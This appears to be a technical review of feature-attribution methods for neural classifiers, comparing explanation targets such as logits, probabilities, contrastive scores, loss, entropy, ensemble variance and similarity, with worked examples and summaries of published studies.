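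Earlier researchers dealt with the problem by replacing the ReLUs with a smoother function after training. When Mehrpanah and colleagues tried this on a ResNet-50, accuracy fell from 77 to 10 per cent, no better than guessing. Explaining the log-probability makes the replacement unnecessary. Saturation doesn't harm their measure, because they scale attributions to the same length before comparing them. They chose the log-probability partly to match existing theory about training, and don't claim that it gives a better explanation than the logit.

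The most direct comparison of the logit and the probability is by Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in an appendix to *Spectral Integrated Gradients for Coarse-to-Fine Feature Attribution*. Their method changes the path that Integrated Gradients takes, introducing the image's large structures first and the fine detail later rather than brightening the whole image evenly. They normally explain the probability, but they repeated their tests with the logit on three datasets and three networks.

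The logit target scored lower than the probability target in all nine settings. The average drop was 0.129, almost a third of the probability target's average score of about 0.40. Kim and colleagues attribute this to "saturated logits", whose gradients they describe as vanishingly small or unstable. Shi and colleagues, by contrast, use logits to avoid saturation. Their account is more convincing as far as the softmax is concerned, since a probability can't exceed 1 and a logit has no upper limit.

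Kim and colleagues also cite the original Integrated Gradients paper as a precedent for using probabilities, while Shi and colleagues cite it as a precedent for working before the softmax. The paper's fireboat example supports Kim and colleagues, because it explained a softmax score. Wang and Wang had warned about this confusion four years earlier. PyTorch classifiers usually output logits, so a user who applies Integrated Gradients to one often explains a logit, even though the original paper used a probability.

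### Matching the test to the target

The drop that Kim and colleagues found probably has more to do with their test than with saturation. Their score, DiffID, adds pixels to an image in order of their attributions, then removes pixels in the same order, and takes the difference between the model's confidence results in the two cases. Confidence is a probability, so the test measures one of the two targets being compared. A second test that measured the logit would make the comparison fairer. The attribution methods ranked in the same order with either target, however, so the paper's main claim about paths doesn't depend on the choice of target.

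A deletion test checks a prediction. If an attribution says that a part contributed 2 units to some quantity, removing that part should lower the quantity by roughly 2. The prediction is about that quantity and no other. In the syringe example, the effects of removing each part are as follows:

| Part removed | Change in screwdriver logit | Logit attribution | Change in log-odds | Weighted contrast |
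|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shaft | −3 | 3 | −0.17 | 0.06 |
| Grip | −2 | 2 | −2 | 2 |
| Barrel | 0 | 0 | +1.40 | −1.46 |

Each attribution predicts changes in its own target well. The logit attribution is exact, and the weighted contrast is slightly off because the log-odds is not linear in the parts. But the logit attribution appears to overstate the shaft's effect and miss the barrel's when we test it on the log-odds. The weighted contrast appears to miss the shaft's effect and include a nonexistent barrel effect when we test it on the logit. A poor score on a mismatched test therefore isn't enough to tell whether the method is inaccurate or accurately explains a different quantity.

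The choice of model output is one reason why comparisons between attribution methods are hard to trust. Yang, Akhtar and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor-based Explainable AI Benchmark for High Fidelity Evaluation of Attribution Methods*, list it among the factors that can distort such comparisons, along with how the finished map is processed. They train networks to respond to a hidden trigger pattern, so they know in advance which pixels caused the prediction. Tests of this kind depend less on the choice of output, but a trigger strong enough to control the prediction may stand out with any reasonable output. If so, these tests would reveal little about close decisions between two classes.

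Matching the test to the target lets a user compare two attribution methods that explain the same quantity. To choose between quantities, the user needs a test of something they care about independently, such as whether the prediction changes. The accuracy results in Wang and Wang's first experiment come closest to this, because none of the four attributions had accuracy as its target. These results support using contrastive targets to explain decisions.

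## Explaining all the likely classes together

When a classifier's decision is close, it gives large probabilities to two or more classes. Xie, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Two-Stage Holistic and Contrastive Explanation of Image Classification*, argue that an explanation should therefore cover the whole output distribution, not just one class.

Their opening example is two photographs of screwdrivers. GoogLeNet, an image network, classified the first correctly, with a probability of 0.49 for "screwdriver" and 0.38 for "syringe", but misclassified the second, with 0.50 for "syringe" and 0.38 for "screwdriver". For each photograph, the Grad-CAM maps for the two classes were almost identical.

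Someone who sees only the top class's map can't tell that the network had trouble choosing. Adding a nearly identical map for the runner-up shows which class was the rival but not why the network chose as it did, as with Rudin's husky and flute maps. Xie and colleagues suggest imagining a user who has to match unlabeled maps to their classes, which would be virtually impossible with maps this similar. When they contrasted the two classes, the screwdriver map highlighted the handle and the syringe map highlighted the shaft.

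Part of this argument doesn't need heatmaps, since the probabilities 0.49 and 0.38 are enough to show that the network was uncertain. When only two classes are likely, explaining the difference between their logits already shows which parts of the image favoured each. The proposal is more useful for photographs with several likely classes, where some are alternative labels for one object and others refer to something else in the picture.

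### Contrasting in two stages

For a photograph with a cello on the right and a guitar on the left, ResNet-50 gave "cello" a probability of 0.839, "acoustic guitar" 0.081, "banjo" 0.036, "violin" 0.021 and "electric guitar" 0.008. Contrasting "cello" with all four other classes mixes the question of which object the label refers to with the question of which instrument that object is.

Xie and colleagues separate the questions by sorting the likely classes into confusion clusters, groups of classes that the network tends to confuse. To find these clusters, they run the network on its training images and list the top classes for each image. They then apply hierarchical latent tree analysis, an algorithm for finding topics in documents, treating each list as a document and the class names as its words. The algorithm arranges all the classes in a tree, where classes that often appear on the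 same lists share a branch. They had first considered grouping classes whose heatmaps overlap, but couldn't find a threshold that suited every image.

The method builds the tree once for each network. For a new image, it keeps only the top classes and cuts the tree at its lowest branches. In this example, that gives the groups {cello, violin} and {acoustic guitar, banjo, electric guitar}. Screwdriver and syringe are close together in the tree, although they are far apart in WordNet, the dictionary-like database behind ImageNet's class hierarchy. Computer mouse and keyboard also share a branch, because they often appear in the same photograph.

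A cluster C can then serve as a single class. Its probability is the sum of its members' probabilities, and its logit is

z_C = log Σ_{c∈C} exp(z_c)

Any attribution method can make a map H_C for this logit. The first stage contrasts the cluster with all the other top classes together, and the second contrasts each class c with the rest of its cluster:

M_C = ReLU(H_C − H_rest)

M_c = S_C × ReLU(H_c − H_{C∖c})

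S_C is 1 where the first-stage map is positive and 0 elsewhere, so the second stage covers only regions that supported the cluster. If there is only one cluster, or a cluster contains only one class, the method has nothing to subtract and uses the plain map.

Before the ReLU, and for methods that are linear in the target, the first stage explains log(P(C) / P(rest)). The second stage explains the log-odds of a class within its cluster. For gradients, this is the weighted contrast computed without the other clusters. Adding the same amount to every logit changes neither quantity, except that with only one cluster it can change the first-stage map, because that map explains the cluster's logit with nothing subtracted.

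For the syringe photograph, take {screwdriver, syringe} as one cluster and spoon as the other. Screwdriver has 62 per cent of the pair's probability and syringe has 38 per cent, so the gradient of the cluster logit weights their rows by 0.62 and 0.38. This gives 3 for the shaft, 1.24 for the grip and 0.57 for the barrel. Subtracting the spoon row and then comparing the pair gives three maps:

| Map | Shaft | Grip | Barrel |
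|---|---|---|---|
| Screwdriver or syringe, against spoon | 2 | 1.24 | 0.57 |
| Screwdriver, against syringe | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| Syringe, against screwdriver | 0 | 0 | 1.5 |

The shaft contributes most to separating the pair from spoon, while the grip and the barrel separate the two classes in the pair. The weighted contrast for screwdriver gave the shaft only 0.06, which hides its role in ruling out spoon. The map for spoon is blank because all three parts favour the pair.

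Restricting the second stage to S_C can remove relevant evidence. Suppose the photograph again contains the dinner plate that lowers the screwdriver logit by 1 and the syringe logit by 2. The plate lowers the cluster logit and doesn't change the spoon logit, so the first-stage map omits it. The second stage must omit it too, although the plate raises screwdriver's lead over syringe from 0.5 to 1.5.

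In the cello photograph, the first stage highlighted the right side for one cluster and the left side for the other. The second stage highlighted the bottom of the instrument's body for "cello" over "violin" and the middle of the strings for "violin" over "cello". Xie and colleagues find this sensible, since the bottom of a cello's body is large.

### Testing the maps

To test whether the maps describe the network, Xie and colleagues deleted the highlighted pixels, strongest first, and tracked a contrastive score, which is the class's probability multiplied by one minus the probability of the other classes in its cluster. This score should fall quickly if the map highlights what favours the class over its rivals. They measured the fall by the area under the curve, which should be small, and by the total drop, which should be large. The second measure includes a penalty for maps that strongly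 highlight more than 5 per cent of the image.

The evaluation used 10,000 ImageNet validation images to compare the two-stage method with separate maps for each class and with two one-stage methods. One of the one-stage methods subtracts the map of all the other top classes from the class's map, and the other multiplies the class's map by the inverse of the other classes' map. In a user study, 60 postgraduates with experience of image networks and 60 first-year undergraduates without it matched pairs of heatmaps to pairs of labels. Each person saw maps from one method, practised with feedback, and then worked on new images. All the figures below are for ResNet-50 with RISE, an attribution method that hides random parts of the image and records the scores.

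| Method | Area (×10⁻³, lower is better) | Drop (×10⁻², higher is better) | Postgraduates' accuracy | Undergraduates' accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate maps | 5.18 | 8.19 | 0.45 | 0.40 |
| One stage, multiplying | 4.96 | 7.01 | 0.57 | 0.51 |
| One stage, subtracting | 4.65 | 8.35 | not tested | not tested |
| Two stages | 4.08 | 8.97 | 0.83 | 0.75 |

The two-stage method also came first on both deletion measures with Grad-CAM and with GoogLeNet. Its users were also more confident. Postgraduates averaged 3.6 out of 5 with it, compared with 1.6 with separate maps. Since guessing would match half the pairs, people learned nothing useful about the contrast from separate maps, and neither group did clearly better than guessing with the multiplied maps.

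The study supports contrast in general more strongly than it supports clustering. The only other contrastive method tested was the multiplying method, which had done worse than subtraction on both deletion measures. Xie and colleagues left out subtraction partly because it is equivalent to their own method when all the likely classes fall in one cluster. They also took the ten pairs of classes from their own tree, using a vote among ten AI researchers that they describe in a supplement. Matching shows only that people can tell the maps apart. With feedback during practice, participants could also learn to match maps that differ consistently for reasons unrelated to the network's decision.

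The deletion measures have a similar bias because they compare a class with the others in its cluster, the same contrast that the second stage explains. The second stage also uses finer settings than the first, such as an earlier layer for Grad-CAM, so some of the improvement may come from finer detail rather than from the clusters.

In *Rethinking Saliency Maps*, Elisha, Cohen and colleagues (2025) object that both measures count only the pixels above a threshold, which makes them unstable for maps with few zeros, which are common for transformers. They also criticise the multiplication for penalising maps when the rival class starts with a low score. In the cello photograph, violin starts at 0.021, so the second factor is 0.979 and the score is nearly equal to cello's own probability. Unless deletion raises violin's probability a lot, the test hardly differs from an ordinary deletion test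 for "cello". Elisha and colleagues instead measure the difference between the two probabilities.

### One tree for several classes

LIME has the same one-class limitation, since it fits a separate linear model for each class. The models may use different parts of the image, and a user has to reconcile them. *LIMEtree* (2020) and its published version, *LIMETREE* (2025), describe a method that replaces the linear models with one decision tree.

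LIMEtree hides parts of the input as LIME does, but records the probabilities of all the classes of interest. It then fits a tree whose branches depend on whether a part is visible and whose leaves each hold one probability per class. For the syringe photograph, the leaf for "all parts visible" would contain 0.62 for screwdriver, 0.37 for syringe and 0.01 for spoon. The leaf for "grip hidden, the rest visible" would contain 0.18 for screwdriver, 0.80 for syringe and 0.02 for spoon. Comparing the two leaves shows that hiding the grip changes the prediction from screwdriver to syringe, and that syringe gains nearly all the probability screwdriver loses.

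The algorithm adds branches until the tree's squared error against the network is low enough. This error is summed over the explained classes and averaged over the altered inputs, which are weighted as in LIME. For images and text, a tree with one leaf for every combination of parts matches the network exactly on every combination. Three parts need eight leaves, but fifteen need 32,768, which is too many to read. As a compromise, a smaller tree can store in each leaf the network's output for the least altered input that reaches it. Statements about those inputs are then exact, but the network may give different probabilities for other inputs that reach the same leaf.

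In tests on the top three classes, the trees in *LIMETREE* approximated the networks better than LIME did, at about two thirds of LIME's complexity. However, complexity here means depth for a tree and the number of coefficients for LIME. With nine parts, a tree of depth six can have 64 leaves, while three LIME models have 27 coefficients in total.

A pilot study with eight people found a similar trade-off. They saw photographs divided into three objects and answered questions such as how the cat's presence affected the model's confidence in the dog. They answered 25 per cent more questions correctly with LIMEtree than with LIME, but they all rated LIMEtree difficult or very difficult to use and LIME easy or very easy. Six of the eight had a background in machine learning, so most users would probably find LIMEtree even harder.

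### Attributing a whole distribution

LIMEtree describes how the distribution changes but doesn't divide the change among the parts. Shapley values can, but ordinarily only for one number at a time. *Explaining a probabilistic prediction on the simplex with Shapley compositions* (Noé, Perelló-Nieto and colleagues, 2024) extends them to give each part a distribution over the classes.

Noé and colleagues add distributions using a method from the statistics of proportions, in which the two probabilities for each class are multiplied and the products are rescaled to sum to 1. Adding each part's Shapley composition to a base distribution in this way gives the model's prediction. They proved that only this attribution satisfies the Shapley requirements of linearity, symmetry and completeness under this kind of addition. They point out that explaining each class's log-odds separately is less coherent,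 because the intermediate steps may not be valid probability distributions.

For a softmax classifier, multiplying probabilities amounts to adding logits. A part's Shapley composition is therefore the softmax of its Shapley values for the individual logits. In the syringe example, with the empty image as the base, the compositions are:

| Part | Screwdriver | Syringe | Spoon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shaft | 0.47 | 0.47 | 0.06 |
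| Grip | 0.79 | 0.11 | 0.11 |
| Barrel | 0.15 | 0.69 | 0.15 |

Multiplying the entries in each column and rescaling the products to sum to 1 gives the classifier's probabilities, 0.615, 0.373 and 0.011. The table also gives the contrast between any two classes. For example, dividing the grip's screwdriver entry by its syringe entry and taking the logarithm gives 2, the grip's contribution to the difference between those two logits. Adding the same amount to every logit doesn't change the table.

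Noé and colleagues draw the compositions as arrows that lead from the base distribution to the prediction. For one iris flower classified as the species *versicolor*, the arrows for petal width and petal length were 1.27 and 1.02 long, and those for the two sepal measurements were shorter than 0.4. The petal-length arrow was almost at right angles to the direction for *virginica*, so petal length barely changed that class's standing relative to the average of the three classes.

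A flat drawing can show three classes, and a three-dimensional one can show four. For ten handwritten digits, Noé and colleagues had to choose comparisons between groups of classes, such as 1 against 7 and 8, using another tree built by clustering. These comparisons use geometric means, so every class in a group counts equally. For the pair against spoon, this gives attributions proportional to 2, 1 and 0.75, whereas the cluster logit gave 2, 1.24 and 0.57 because it gives more weight to the likelier class. The two sets of attributions could differ greatly if the group included a very unlikely class. The experiments used small classifiers with few features, and the amount of computation grows with the number of features, as it does for ordinary Shapley values.

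In *Explaining Probabilistic Models with Distributional Values*, Franceschi, Donini and colleagues (2024) treat the output as a random draw of one label. For each part and each pair of classes, they calculate the probability that adding the part changes the label from one class to the other, averaged over the sets of parts already present. To draw a label, they add random noise to every logit and pick the class with the highest total, using the same noise before and after adding the part.

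When the shaft and barrel are already visible in the syringe photograph, adding the grip flips the label from syringe to screwdriver with probability 0.425 and from spoon to screwdriver with probability 0.013. Together these flips raise the probability of screwdriver from 0.178 to 0.615.

Franceschi and colleagues applied the method to ResNet-50, keeping the 25 most likely classes and merging the rest into "other". In a photograph that the network labelled "Egyptian cat", the ears and tail changed the label from "fox squirrel" to "Egyptian cat", and a paw changed it from "plastic bag". For a photograph of a sweet shop that the network labelled "shoe shop", the maps suggested that the network had mistaken bottles in the background for shoes.

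The flips depend on an assumption about the random draw. Different exact ways of drawing the labels can give different values, although Franceschi and colleagues state that they all give the same ones. Instead of using the noise method, we could lay the three probabilities end to end on a line, in the order of the table, and choose the label by where a random point falls. The label would have the same distribution as under the noise method, both before and after the grip appears. But 0.013 of the draws would now flip from spoon to syringe, although the grip does nothing for either class. The noise method gives the more natural answer here, but the network supplies only the probabilities before and after, and these don't determine which labels flip.

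### More to read and more to choose

Each of these methods gives the user more to look at. The two-stage explanation of the cello photograph has seven maps, two for the clusters and five for the classes. With 25 classes and "other", a part has 650 possible flips, so someone must decide which to show.

Someone must also decide which classes count as likely. In their experiments, Xie and colleagues kept the smallest number of top classes whose probabilities add up to more than 0.95, up to a maximum of five. For the cello photograph, this rule would have kept only cello, acoustic guitar and banjo, which add up to 0.956. Dropping violin would have removed the contrast between the cello's body and its strings. In the syringe example, the rule would drop spoon, which would change the first-stage value for the shaft from 2 to 3.

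A limit of five classes can also leave out much of the probability when the network is very unsure. Xie and colleagues show a photograph of a padlock for which ResNet-50's top five classes were necklace, whistle, magnetic compass, stopwatch and wall clock. These had a combined probability of only 0.53, and "padlock" was not among them. The maps still suggested that the network had treated two keys as the hands of a clock.

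The clusters determine which comparisons a user sees. In another photograph, the correct class was "gown", but ResNet-50 gave "hoopskirt" 0.54, "gown" 0.22 and "groom" 0.14. Ordinary Grad-CAM maps for all three were essentially the same. The two-stage method was a clear improvement, highlighting the large skirt for "hoopskirt", the woman's body for "gown" and the man's face for "groom". However, it put "gown" in a cluster with "groom", presumably because brides and grooms appear together in photographs. It therefore contrasted "gown" with "groom", and "hoopskirt" with all the other classes together, but never contrasted the wrong prediction, "hoopskirt", directly with the correct class, "gown".

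Elisha and colleagues instead group ImageNet's classes by their meaning in WordNet, so that a user can ask why a network classified a dog as a husky rather than another kind of dog. These groups are easier to understand than clusters learned from a network's outputs, and they don't have to be rebuilt for each network. But they would put screwdriver and syringe in different groups, so they wouldn't capture the confusion in the two photographs that Xie and colleagues started from.

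## Explaining loss, uncertainty and other functions of the outputs

Attribution methods can also explain numbers that don't belong to any class, such as the size of an error, the uncertainty of a prediction, a predicted price or the similarity of two pictures.

### What can serve as a target

A target has to give a single number for each input. Gradient methods also need it to be differentiable, while methods that hide parts of the input, such as LIME and Shapley values, only need to compute it. For example, the target could be 1 if the network's answer is correct and 0 if it is wrong. This score is flat except where it jumps between 0 and 1, so its gradient is nearly always zero, but Shapley values can still divide it among the parts of an image.

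The target's value at the baseline should also be interpretable, because complete attributions sum to the target's change from that value. In the syringe example, the three classes are equally likely at the baseline, an empty image, so entropy, a measure of uncertainty defined below, is log 3, or about 1.10. Entropy is 0.717 for the photograph, so complete attributions for entropy sum to about −0.38 and explain why the network is less uncertain about the photograph than about the empty image. If the network had been confident about the empty image, the sum could have been positive for the same photograph.

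### Loss

The loss measures how badly a prediction fits the true answer. For classifiers it is usually the cross-entropy, −log p_y, where p_y is the probability the model assigns to the true class. This is the log-probability with its sign reversed, so a positive attribution means that a part increased the loss.

For the syringe photograph, the loss is 0.985. Gradient times input gives −0.02 for the shaft, 1.23 for the grip and −0.94 for the barrel, so the grip raises the loss and the barrel lowers it. These values sum to 0.27, although the loss is 0.11 lower than at the baseline, because gradient times input isn't complete for a curved function. The exact Shapley values, −0.18, 0.98 and −0.92, have the correct total and also show that the grip raises the loss.

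In *Explainable AI for Trees*, Lundberg, Erion and colleagues (2019) used attributions of loss to monitor a hospital model that predicted how long a medical procedure would take. The model used 2,185 features and records of 147,000 procedures. Their method, often called TreeSHAP, efficiently computes exact Shapley values for models built from decision trees. They simulated a deployment on past records and used the method to divide the model's error on each procedure among the features. A useful feature normally has a negative attribution because it reduces the error. If its attributions start to rise, the feature may have become less reliable.

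As a test, the researchers swapped the labels of two operating rooms partway through the data. The model's overall error didn't reveal the swap, but the attributions for the room did. The attributions also revealed a period of corrupted data that wasn't visible in the overall error. With so many features, ordinary variation in the average error can easily hide a fault in one. However, the researchers knew which room to look at. A hospital would have to monitor all 2,185 features, and some would show alarming changes by chance.

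Averaging such attributions over a dataset shows which features a model relies on in general. Covert, Lundberg and Lee proposed a method for this, called SAGE, in *Understanding Global Feature Contributions With Additive Importance Measures* (2020). It computes Shapley values for the function

v(S) = −E[ℓ(f(X_S, X′_rest), Y)] + constant

where ℓ is the loss, S is a set of features that keep their true values, and the remaining features take random values. The minus sign means that helpful features get positive values. According to *iSAGE* (2023), which adapts the method to continuous streams of data, the values sum to the expected improvement in loss over using the mean prediction.

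A feature with a high SAGE value can still cause particular errors. A grip probably helps a classifier recognise most screwdrivers, even though it caused the error here. Sarpong and Commey caution against using SAGE values to choose which features to keep. For example, two duplicate features share the credit, so both could rank below a less useful feature that has no duplicate.

### Uncertainty

Computing the loss requires the true answer. A hospital learns how long an operation took on the same day, but in online advertising a sale may come a week after someone sees the advertisement. Watson, O'Hara and colleagues (2023), in *Explaining Predictive Uncertainty with Information Theoretic Shapley Values*, give this example to argue for explaining entropy, which needs no labels:

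H = −Σ_k p_k log p_k

Entropy is zero when one class has all the probability and highest when every class has the same probability. It is also the expected loss if the true class were drawn at random from the network's own probabilities. For the syringe photograph, the loss would be 0.485 if the label were screwdriver, 0.985 if it were syringe and 4.485 if it were spoon. The average of these losses, weighted by the three probabilities, is the entropy, 0.717. When a network gives nearly all the probability to a wrong class, the entropy is low but the loss is high.

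The derivative of entropy with respect to a logit is

∂H/∂z_k = −p_k (log p_k + H)

Raising a logit therefore lowers the entropy if that class's probability is above exp(−H), which is 0.49 here, and increases it otherwise. The weights are −0.143 for screwdriver, 0.100 for syringe and 0.042 for spoon. They sum to zero, so adding the same amount to every logit doesn't affect the explanation. Gradient times input gives −0.085 for the shaft, −0.285 for the grip and 0.150 for the barrel. The grip reduces the entropy by strengthening the leading class, and the barrel increases it by strengthening the runner-up.

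Watson and colleagues use a simple case to show what ordinary attributions leave out. Suppose an outcome is normally distributed with mean X and standard deviation Z. An attribution of the predicted mean assigns all the credit to X and none to Z, although Z determines how far off the prediction is likely to be. An attribution of the entropy assigns credit to Z.

In their experiments, the attributions sum to the entropy for one input minus the average entropy over all inputs, so a positive total means the model is more uncertain than usual. They also define a version that sums to the information the input provides about the outcome, compared with knowing none of its features. Both versions explain entropy, but the same input can have a positive total in one and a negative total in the other.

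Watson and colleagues tried the method on images, text and tables. The upper loop of a handwritten 9 reduced a network's uncertainty about whether the digit was a 4 or a 9. In a film review, the sentence "This is not Great Cinema but I was most entertained" increased a network's uncertainty about whether the review was positive. These examples are plausible, but there was no known answer to check them against.

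In a more informative test on four small datasets, Watson and colleagues added a little noise to one randomly chosen feature in each test set, which made the predictions more uncertain. The attributions identified the altered feature each time. Some of that feature's attributions were large and negative, so an unusual value can also make a model more certain.

### Evidence can raise or lower uncertainty

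Attributions of entropy are harder to interpret than attributions of a logit, because the same evidence can raise or lower entropy depending on what else the image contains. The following table compares three attributions of entropy for the syringe photograph:

| Part | Gradient times input | Change when the part is added last | Shapley value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shaft | −0.085 | −0.167 | −0.207 |
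| Grip | −0.285 | 0.140 | −0.163 |
| Barrel | 0.150 | 0.276 | −0.012 |

The first two columns give different results for the grip. Without the grip, the classifier gives syringe a probability of 0.80, and the entropy is 0.577. If we add the grip gradually, the probability of screwdriver first rises to match that of syringe, which raises the entropy, and then exceeds it, which lowers the entropy again. The gradient describes only the end of this process, where the entropy is falling, but over the whole process the grip raises the entropy.

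The barrel's Shapley value is almost zero for a different reason. The Shapley value averages over every order of adding the parts, and the barrel's effects in different orders nearly cancel. Adding the barrel to an empty image lowers the entropy by 0.267, because the barrel is then the only evidence, and it favors one class. Adding it after the shaft and the grip raises the entropy by 0.276.

The barrel supports syringe in both cases. A heatmap can show it as a source of uncertainty even if it isn't blurred, unfamiliar or ambiguous, because it may be a clear sign of a class that other parts of the image count against.

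### Uncertainty about several outputs

When a model forecasts several things at once, we can explain the uncertainty of each forecast separately or of all of them together, and the choice can change which inputs get credit. Suppose a weather model gives rain a 50 per cent chance on Saturday and again on Sunday. Each day has an entropy of 0.69, and if the days are independent, the whole forecast has an entropy of 1.39. Suppose one input, such as a slow-moving weather system, leads the model to predict that it will rain either on both days or on neither, with each day's chance still at 50 per cent. The entropy of the whole forecast falls to 0.69, but the entropy of each day is unchanged, so explaining the days separately gives this input no credit.

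Koenen, Battistin and colleagues (2026), in *A Hierarchy of Entropy-Shapley Games for Multivariate Predictive Uncertainty*, extend Watson and colleagues' method to such forecasts. Users can explain each output's own entropy, each output's entropy given the earlier ones, or the entropy of all the outputs together. For outputs Y₁ to Y_T, the last two are connected by the chain rule of entropy:

H(Y₁, …, Y_T) = H(Y₁) + H(Y₂ | Y₁) + … + H(Y_T | Y₁, …, Y_{T−1})

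Shapley values are linear, so a feature's attribution for the whole forecast is the sum of its attributions for the terms on the right. In the weather example, all of the input's attribution comes from the Sunday term, because once the input is known, Saturday's weather determines Sunday's. This division depends on the order of the outputs, and that order is natural for a forecast but would be arbitrary for a set of unrelated predictions.

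Koenen and colleagues also cite a proof that an attribution method for several outputs must treat each output separately if it meets the usual Shapley requirements. Explaining how the outputs depend on one another requires first expressing that dependence as a single number.

### Disagreement between models

Another way to measure uncertainty is to train several models and see how much they disagree. Bley, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2024), in *Explaining Predictive Uncertainty by Exposing Second-Order Effects*, explain the variance of the predictions y₁ to y_M of M models:

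s² = (1/M) Σ_m (y_m − ȳ)²

where ȳ is the average prediction. The variance contains products of predictions, so they attribute it to pairs of features. They first explain each model's prediction with an ordinary method, such as relevance propagation. The contribution of features i and j is then the covariance, across the models, of the attributions for i and j. If each model's attributions sum to its prediction, the contributions of all the pairs sum to s².

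A pair's contribution can be negative. Suppose one model attributes 3 to feature A and 1 to feature B, while another attributes 1 to A and 3 to B. Both predict 4, so the variance of their predictions is zero. The covariance method gives 1 to A alone, 1 to B alone and −2 to the interaction between them. Each feature's attribution differs between the models, but the differences cancel in the prediction.

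People usually want one number per feature, and there are two simple ways to get it. The diagonal summary ignores the interactions, so A and B each get 1, and their total of 2 doesn't match the variance of zero. The marginal summary splits each interaction equally between its two features, so A and B both get zero. These scores add up correctly but no longer show the disagreement. Removing A from both models would leave predictions of 1 and 3 and raise the variance from zero to 1, even though the diagonal summary marks A as a source of uncertainty.

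Bley and colleagues compared the summaries on seven regression datasets, each with an ensemble of ten networks. They removed features in order of attribution and measured the area under the curve of the remaining variance, where a smaller area is better. With relevance propagation, the diagonal summary averaged 0.269 and the marginal summary 0.284. Applying relevance propagation to the variance in the usual way gave 0.288, and sampled Shapley values gave 0.303. The diagonal summary was best or joint best on six datasets, and Shapley values were best on the seventh.

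The improvement seems to come mainly from leaving out the interactions. For ReLU networks without bias terms, gradient times input applied directly to the variance gives exactly twice the marginal summary. The two had similar scores, 0.338 and 0.343, while the diagonal version of gradient times input scored 0.291. Bley and colleagues suggest that interactions are reliable only close to the original input, and the test moves further from that input with every feature it removes.

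They also tested the method on a known gap in the training data. They trained five networks to classify faces as male or female without any photographs of people wearing glasses, then fine-tuned copies on the missing photographs. Before fine-tuning, glasses were a main source of uncertainty, and afterwards their contribution fell sharply. The test used the 100 photographs with glasses whose uncertainty had fallen most, which guaranteed some fall but not that the glasses would account for it. An experiment with hats had the same result.

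Interactions can still be useful when someone inspects them directly. Bley and colleagues explained the uncertainty of German electricity price forecasts during a storm in February 2020. Around midnight, the strongest interactions were between high renewable production and low demand. This suggested that the difference between demand and renewable production mattered more than either alone. They then checked the whole month and found that uncertainty was higher when this difference was small.

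### Regression and the choice of reference value

A regression model predicts a quantity, such as a price or an age, and complete attributions have the same unit as the prediction. *Toward Explainable AI for Regression Models* (Letzgus, Wagner and colleagues, 2021) argues that users should choose a reference value ỹ and explain f(x) − ỹ. The reference value plays much the same role as a classifier's contrast class. For instance, someone may want to know why a model values an item at 1,200 dollars rather than its usual 1,000.

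In their main example, two people bid 1,100 and 900 for an item, and the item sells for the higher bid. With a reference value of zero, the Shapley values are 650 for the first bidder and 450 for the second, because either bid alone would have produced a sale. But if the seller won't accept less than 1,000, the seller's gain is 100, all of it due to the first bidder.

Subtracting 1,000 from the model's output doesn't give this second explanation. A constant has zero gradient and cancels in every difference that a Shapley value averages, so the attributions would still be 650 and 450. One solution is to use a baseline input for which the model predicts 1,000, but there may be many such inputs, which can give different explanations. Another is to explain max(0, f(x) − 1,000), which gives the bidders 100 and 0.

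Relevance propagation doesn't use a baseline input, so Letzgus and colleagues change the network instead. They either rewrite its last layers so that it keeps the same predictions relative to ỹ, or train a copy to predict f(x) − ỹ. They tested both on five small datasets, using the Shapley values of the clipped function as the correct answer. Compared with rescaling the original attributions, rewriting the layers reduced the squared error by more than 22 per cent and training a copy by 17 per cent.

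They also explained a network that estimates people's ages from photographs. For a 96-year-old, nearly the whole face contributed to the difference from a reference age of 10. With a reference age of 80, the explanation concentrated on the area around the eyes. As with the spoonbill and the fox, almost everything is relevant when the comparison is distant.

Retraining can make an explanation clearer, but it can also change the network's predictions, so the new explanation may not apply to the original network. Letzgus and colleagues explained a network that predicts the energy needed to separate a molecule into atoms. With a reference of zero, the explanation assigned most of the energy to the atoms themselves, which made it hard to see the differences between chemical bonds. After retraining with a typical energy per atom as the reference, the double bonds and aromatic rings stood out. But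 when they stretched one bond in a molecule, the predicted energy changed by 1.45 electronvolts in the original network and 2.46 in the retrained one.

### Similarity

Search engines and face-recognition systems often compare items by a similarity score. A network φ turns each item into a list of numbers, and the score is the dot product of two such lists:

y(x, x′) = Σ_m φ_m(x) φ_m(x′)

A feature of one picture makes it similar to another picture only if the other has something that matches it. *Building and Interpreting Deep Similarity Models* (Eberle, Büttner and colleagues, 2020) therefore attributes the score to pairs of features, one from each picture. Its method, BiLRP, uses relevance propagation to explain every φ_m for both pictures. For each pair of features, it multiplies the two attributions for each φ_m and sums the products over m. In ReLU networks without bias terms, the pairs'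 contributions add up to the similarity score.

Eberle and colleagues used the method to see why VGG-16 produces similar features for some pictures. In a video of a footballer taking a corner kick, nearby frames had high similarity scores, but much of the similarity came from the stationary corner flag rather than the moving player. They also compared two scanned astronomical tables with identical content. VGG-16 matched the borders of the tables and didn't distinguish between different pairs of digits, while a network built for the task matched the correct digits.

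These are individual examples, but they show how a similarity score can be high for a poor reason. The explanations are also large, because comparing two pictures with 1,000 regions each produces a million pairs. Eberle and colleagues therefore grouped pixels into blocks before displaying the results. More recent work applies BiLRP to text. The survey *Interpretable Text Embeddings and Text Similarity Explanation* (2025) describes a related method, integrated Jacobians, which also scores pairs but averages gradients along a path, as Integrated Gradients does.

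### Tracing predictions to training examples

Choosing an output function also matters when someone traces a prediction to the training examples behind it instead of to parts of the input. A common approach estimates how much a training document d affected the answer to a query q:

τ(d, q) = ∇L(q)ᵀ K⁻¹ ∇L(d)

The gradients here are with respect to the network's parameters, and K is a matrix that describes the curvature of the training loss. Roughly, a document scores highly if training on it would change the parameters in a direction that lowers the loss on the query.

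The loss L is usually the cross-entropy, whose gradient is 1 − p times that of the negative log-odds, where p is the probability of the correct answer. This factor disappears from a rescaled heatmap, but it matters here because a training document contains many tokens (words or pieces of words), each with its own probability. If the network gives one token a probability of 0.99 and another 0.5, cross-entropy multiplies their log-odds gradients by 0.01 and 0.5. The document's score then depends mostly on the tokens the network hasn't learned well. If the query's answer is a single token, its factor is the same for every document and doesn't change their ranking.

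This is a problem for anyone looking for the source of a fact, because learning the fact from that document may be what made the network confident about it. Park and colleagues used log-odds as the output function in *TRAK* (2023), a fast method for tracing predictions to training data. However, TRAK also multiplies each training example's contribution by 1 − p, which restores the factor log-odds had removed. *Small-to-Large Generalization* (2025) describes a version for language models that averages the output function over all next-token predictions in a text.

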